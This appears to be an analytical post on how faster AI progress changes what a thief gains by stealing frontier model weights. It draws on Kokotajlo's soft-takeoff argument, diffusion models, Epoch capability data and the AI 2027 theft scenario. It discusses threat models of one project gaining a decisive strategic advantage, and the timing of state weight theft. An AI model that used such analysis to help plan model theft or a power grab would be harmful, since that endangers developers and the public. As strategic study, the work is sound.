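Kokotajlo argued that a single project could come to dominate the world even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world gradually, like an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. Many people had expected otherwise because competitors would always be close behind. But weapons have improved so quickly since the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, that a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the required lead should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology. He put the chance that some project would gain a large enough advantage to dominate at 30% or more.

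For this to work, the leader also has to keep its lead as progress accelerates. Kokotajlo imagined projects that either publish their discoveries or keep them secret. A project that can use more ideas finds new ones faster, so a secretive leader pulls further ahead. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would be much the same as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb.

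In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained the mistake with two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart and accelerate in the same way. The distance between them grows, but the second car always passes a given point three seconds after the first. If each gains 3 meters per second every second, the first car is 31.5 meters ahead after five seconds and 76.5 meters ahead after ten.

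Then he added a strong wind that pushes both cars. The wind stands for public discoveries, which every project can use. In his example, they supply 90% of the leader's new ideas. Suppose the cars are 30 meters apart and moving at 10 meters per second, so the second car is three seconds behind. If the wind speeds both up to 30 meters per second, they are still 30 meters apart, but the second car is only one second behind.

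When everyone speeds up, leads measured in time automatically shrink. If everyone moves ten times as fast, keeping a three-year lead is almost as hard as extending it to 30 years would have been at the old speed. Kokotajlo still thought a company could gain a decisive advantage if it made about 30% of the relevant progress by itself.

A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and said he would love to see data on it. The same question applies to stolen weights, where the lead can be measured as a capability gap or as a lag in time.

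### If both sides speed up

If a follower is six months behind a frontier that rises by 14 ECI points a year, the capability gap is 7 points. If both double their pace today to 28 points a year, the gap stays at 7 points, but the follower needs only three months to reach today's frontier instead of six. Its standing lag falls gradually, by a month every month, until it reaches three months and stays there.

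If frontier progress doubles in speed, a stolen model goes out of date twice as fast. The frontier moves 7 points ahead of a newly released model in three months instead of six. A thief that takes a month-old model therefore gains two months of early access (3 − 1) instead of five. Each of those months contains 2.3 points of progress instead of 1.2, but this doesn't make up for the lost time. On the day of the theft, the stolen model is 4.7 points better than the thief's own best model, compared with 5.8 points at the old pace.

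Delays also matter more. If the thief needs a month to get the model running, early access falls from four months to one. Defenders also have less time to prepare. A company that needs four months to prepare for a new capability is ready in time if followers are six months behind, but if they are three months behind, it is exposed for a month even if nobody steals anything.

A thief with continuing access would have to steal more often to stay as close to the frontier. If it steals a month-old model every three months, it is 2.5 months behind on average, which is a gap of 2.9 points at the old pace and 5.8 at the new one. If Kokotajlo is right that spying won't speed up along with research, thieves will find it hard to steal more often.

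### If only the leader speeds up

Now suppose only the leader doubles its pace, perhaps because it is using an unreleased model for its own research. The follower continues to gain 14 points a year:

| Months since the speed-up began | Capability gap | Standing lag | Time to match the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 10.5 points | 6 months | 9 months |
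| 6 | 14 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 21 points | 9 months | 18 months |
| 18 | 28 points | 12 months | 24 months |

The standing lag stays at six months for the first six months after the speed-up, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old pace. In month 6, the follower reaches the level where the frontier stood when the speed-up began. But the frontier is now 14 points higher, and the follower needs a year to gain those points.

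In general, if the follower starts L months behind and the leader's pace rises n-fold, then after t months

time to match the newest model = L + (n − 1) × t

The standing lag stays at L until month L and then grows by 1 − 1/n months every month.

Most published comparisons report the standing lag, so in this situation they would understate how much a thief gains by stealing the newest model. Suppose someone steals a month-old model in month 6. The published lag of six months would suggest that the thief gets the model five months early. But the follower wouldn't match that model until month 16, so the thief gets it ten months early. The stolen model is also 11.7 points better than the thief's own, twice the usual head start. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 points double the length of task a model can complete, so the stolen model could handle tasks about five times as long.

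The stolen model still falls behind the leader's models twice as fast as before. Stealing it is worth more because the thief would be much worse off without it.

A thief with only one chance has a reason to wait in this case. Each month of waiting adds a month to the early access it will eventually get. In month 6 it could have ten months of early access now or 11 next month, so waiting pays if the chance of losing its way in during that month is below one in 11, or about 9%. (This counts only months of early access. A thief in a hurry to use the model would value them differently.)

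### If knowledge spreads at a fixed rate

In reality a follower learns from the leader, so when the leader speeds up, the follower speeds up somewhat too. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, described two ways this might happen. They wanted to explain why some people adopt new technology sooner than others, and had noticed that better-educated American farmers adopted it earlier.

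In their first model, the technology people use today is the best that existed a fixed number of years ago, and education shortens that delay. This is like Kokotajlo's example of two cars, without the wind. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a follower six months behind stays six months behind, but the gap doubles from 7 points to 14.

Nelson and Phelps found this unsatisfactory, because people have more reason to adopt new techniques when those techniques are more profitable. In their second model, the speed of adoption depends on how much there is left to adopt. If T is the best technology available and A is the level the follower has reached, then

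yearly increase in A = φ × (T − A)

where φ measures how quickly the follower absorbs what is already known. Let T grow at a constant rate λ. If the follower grows more slowly than this, the gap widens, which gives it more to learn and speeds it up. If it grows faster, the gap narrows and it slows down. In the long run it grows at the same rate as the frontier, with a constant proportional gap:

(T − A) / A = λ/φ

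The frontier is then 1 + λ/φ times the follower's level. The lag is the time the frontier took to grow by that factor, so

lag in years = ln(1 + λ/φ) / λ

When λ rises, the proportional gap widens, but the lag gets shorter. As a rough application to AI, let T and A be effective compute, and suppose the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so λ is ln 12, or 2.48. If φ is 1, the frontier has 3.5 times the follower's effective compute and the lag is 6.0 months. If λ doubles, so that effective compute grows 144-fold a year, the frontier has 6.0 times as much and the lag is 4.3 months. If the original pace corresponds to 14 ECI points a year, doubling λ widens the gap from 7 points to about 10.

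The follower could return to its old proportional gap only by doubling φ as well. Nelson and Phelps treated φ as a product of education. For an AI developer, φ probably depends on its researchers and how many experiments they can run, neither of which comes with stolen weights.

The table compares what a thief gets from a month-old model in each of these situations:

| What happens | Time to match the newest model | Capability gap | Early access from the theft | Head start over the thief's own model |
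|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 6 months | 7 points | 5 months | 5.8 points |
| Both sides double their pace | 3 months | 7 points | 2 months | 4.7 points |
| Knowledge spreads at a fixed rate | 4.3 months | 10 points | 3.3 months | 7.7 points |
| The follower copies after a fixed delay | 6 months | 14 points | 5 months | 11.7 points |
| Only the leader doubles its pace, six months on | 12 months | 14 points | 10 months | 11.7 points |

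Doubling the frontier's pace can cut the early access from five months to two, or raise it to ten, depending on how much of the speed-up the follower would get without stealing anything.

### Has the frontier already sped up?

Frontier progress has sped up at least once. Epoch AI found that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. The analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch tested 5,000 possible dates for the change of pace and chose April 2024 because it fitted the data best.

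Progress probably did speed up. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines beat a single straight line 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how heavily it penalized the extra complexity. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. The date and size of the change are rather uncertain. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date, and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

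Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had been accelerating smoothly all along, which the first analysis did not. It compared eight kinds of curve, including exponential ones and one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the later data. On three of the four measures tested, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models brought a single jump and then progress two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the shape of the growth remains uncertain.

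The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, based on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. For a thief who wants a model for some other purpose, the frontier may therefore be moving more slowly than the ECI suggests.

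Epoch AI updated the analysis with data up to 1 September 2026. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. So the public frontier sped up in 2024 and then kept roughly the same pace for two years. By the end of the summer, the trend line had reached 165, while the highest score was still Fable 5's 162.5, a shortfall within the range Epoch would expect by chance.

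Developers' internal figures look different. METR's figure for Anthropic was a 1.9-fold speed-up. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the company had earlier calculated speed-ups of between 1.86 and 4.28 times. Epoch's list contains no score for Mythos Preview, so it may have missed part of an acceleration that had so far happened mainly inside Anthropic. The apparent acceleration could also be a result of how Anthropic's tests work.

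*METR Time Horizons* expects the faster pace to be temporary. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, and the post's title gives a revised figure of tenfold a year. The post attributes much of this increase to developers rapidly scaling up the compute they spent on reinforcement learning. They can't keep increasing it so fast once it makes up a sizable fraction of their spending, so the post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

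### Did the followers keep pace?

If both sides had sped up equally in 2024, followers' lags should have roughly halved. Epoch's September scores make it possible to check this for Chinese developers. The table shows some of the models that set a record, and the first Chinese model to match each one:

| Record-setting model | Release date | First Chinese model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
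| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18.2 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 months |

Everything depends on GPT-4. It was so far ahead of its time that it led the index for about a year, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports, while the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. With GPT-4 included, the five record-setters from before the reasoning era took Chinese developers 8.1 months to match on average. Without it, the average is 5.6 months. The ten matched since then took 6.5. So the time either fell by a fifth or rose slightly, and in neither case did it halve. (These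 are comparisons of central scores, and the older scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI, using an earlier edition of the index, found that the longest Chinese lag since 2023 was 14 months.)

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found something similar on WeirdML. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 followed o1-preview much sooner but didn't fully catch up.

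Chinese developers sped up. Between Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, their best score rose by 15.5 points a year, about as fast as the frontier, but their lag in months did not shrink. Of the situations above, the fixed delay fits this best. It also makes some sense, because copying a new method takes a follower several months however fast the frontier is moving.

If that pattern continues and frontier progress speeds up further, a theft would still give about five months of early access, but capability would advance more in each of those months.

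It is harder to tell whether a leader has recently started to pull away on its own. A flat standing lag doesn't rule this out, because the lag stays flat for the first several months even if the follower hasn't sped up. The capability gap would widen sooner. In Epoch's September scores, the Chinese gap reached 10.7 points when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, then fell to 5.2 points with Kimi K3 in July. So up to the summer, the leaders' public models weren't steadily pulling away. The gap of 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index in early December could be the start of such a trend or another high point in the usual cycle.

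### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a theft that happens while AI progress is accelerating. In the scenario, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain, in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute.

Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders can steal the current model now or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain tightening its security first. They decide to wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept for internal use, where it triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

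By the autumn, DeepCent is about two months behind instead of six. But OpenBrain then has Agent-4, which speeds up its algorithmic progress about 50 times, so two months bring more progress than eight years did at the old pace. The theft has helped DeepCent stay close in time, but the gap in capability has become very large. This fits the view Kokotajlo reached after correcting his argument, that a leader can be fewer months ahead than before and still be further ahead in ideas.

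The outcome assumes, among other things, that OpenBrain protects its weights well enough to stop criminals but not a determined state. The companion security forecast gives reasons to expect this. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI companies had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated those companies. This is second-hand, but if it is true, a thief might get more than one chance. In the scenario, Chinese spies also constantly collect algorithmic secrets, so DeepCent doesn't depend on the weights alone.

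The scenario's most important assumption is how much AI will speed up AI research. OpenBrain's AI doubles the speed of its algorithmic progress by about the beginning of 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is surprisingly close to that, though the two aren't quite the same quantity and METR's range easily allows for a slower path. The similarity also doesn't show that the speedup could grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50 within a year.

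The blogger titotal criticized the forecasting models behind the dates, pointing out that one of the curves reaches superhuman ability within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected to the assumption that the leader's abilities shoot up while everyone else's stay roughly where they are. If he is right, followers would share more of the acceleration anyway, so a thief would gain less early access.

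If the acceleration comes after 2027, China will have had longer to build up its own chip industry and could do more with whatever it stole. But it might also have less need to steal.

### Can a thief without chips share in the acceleration?

A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run far fewer copies of a stolen model and far fewer experiments. The leader's progress might therefore speed up while the thief's mostly doesn't, even though both have the same model.

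One reply is that the first copies of the model speed up research the most. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-3, the successor to the stolen model, gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed. Overall algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because programming is just one part of research and each extra programmer helps less than the last. A thief with far fewer copies would lose some of this gain, but much less than nine-tenths of it.

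For a rough idea of how much less, suppose the extra progress from AI workers rises with the square root of their number. A thief with a tenth as many copies as the leader then gets about a third of the leader's extra progress. If the leader works at four times the old pace, the thief works at about twice the old pace. By the formula above, the thief's lag would eventually grow by half a month every month, compared with three-quarters of a month with no AI help. The thief would still need continuing access, or more chips, to stop falling behind.

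The square root is only an illustration, and it ignores experiments. If research depends mainly on how many experiments a developer can run, a thief with a tenth of the chips gets much less than the square root implies. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has stayed nearly flat, which suggests that research may depend on them in this way. But a shortage of experiments would also slow the leader, so the frontier would not pull away as quickly. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at 50 times human speed, yet progress speeds up no more than 50-fold because OpenBrain lacks the compute for more experiments.

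A thief could also concentrate its chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, while China eventually has 10% and puts almost half of that into DeepCent. DeepCent therefore has about a quarter of OpenBrain's compute, and under the square-root rule it would work at 2.5 times the old pace when OpenBrain works at four times. The realistic deficit for Chinese developers now is larger, at tenfold. A government could narrow that deficit by pooling several companies' chips, but those companies would have to give up their own models and customers.

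Limited compute therefore probably reduces how much a thief gains from faster progress, but doesn't eliminate the gain. The leader's chips protect its lead most if progress depends on experiments, and least if a modest number of very capable AI systems doing research can find better methods that need less compute. No developer has yet had AI systems good enough at research to test this.
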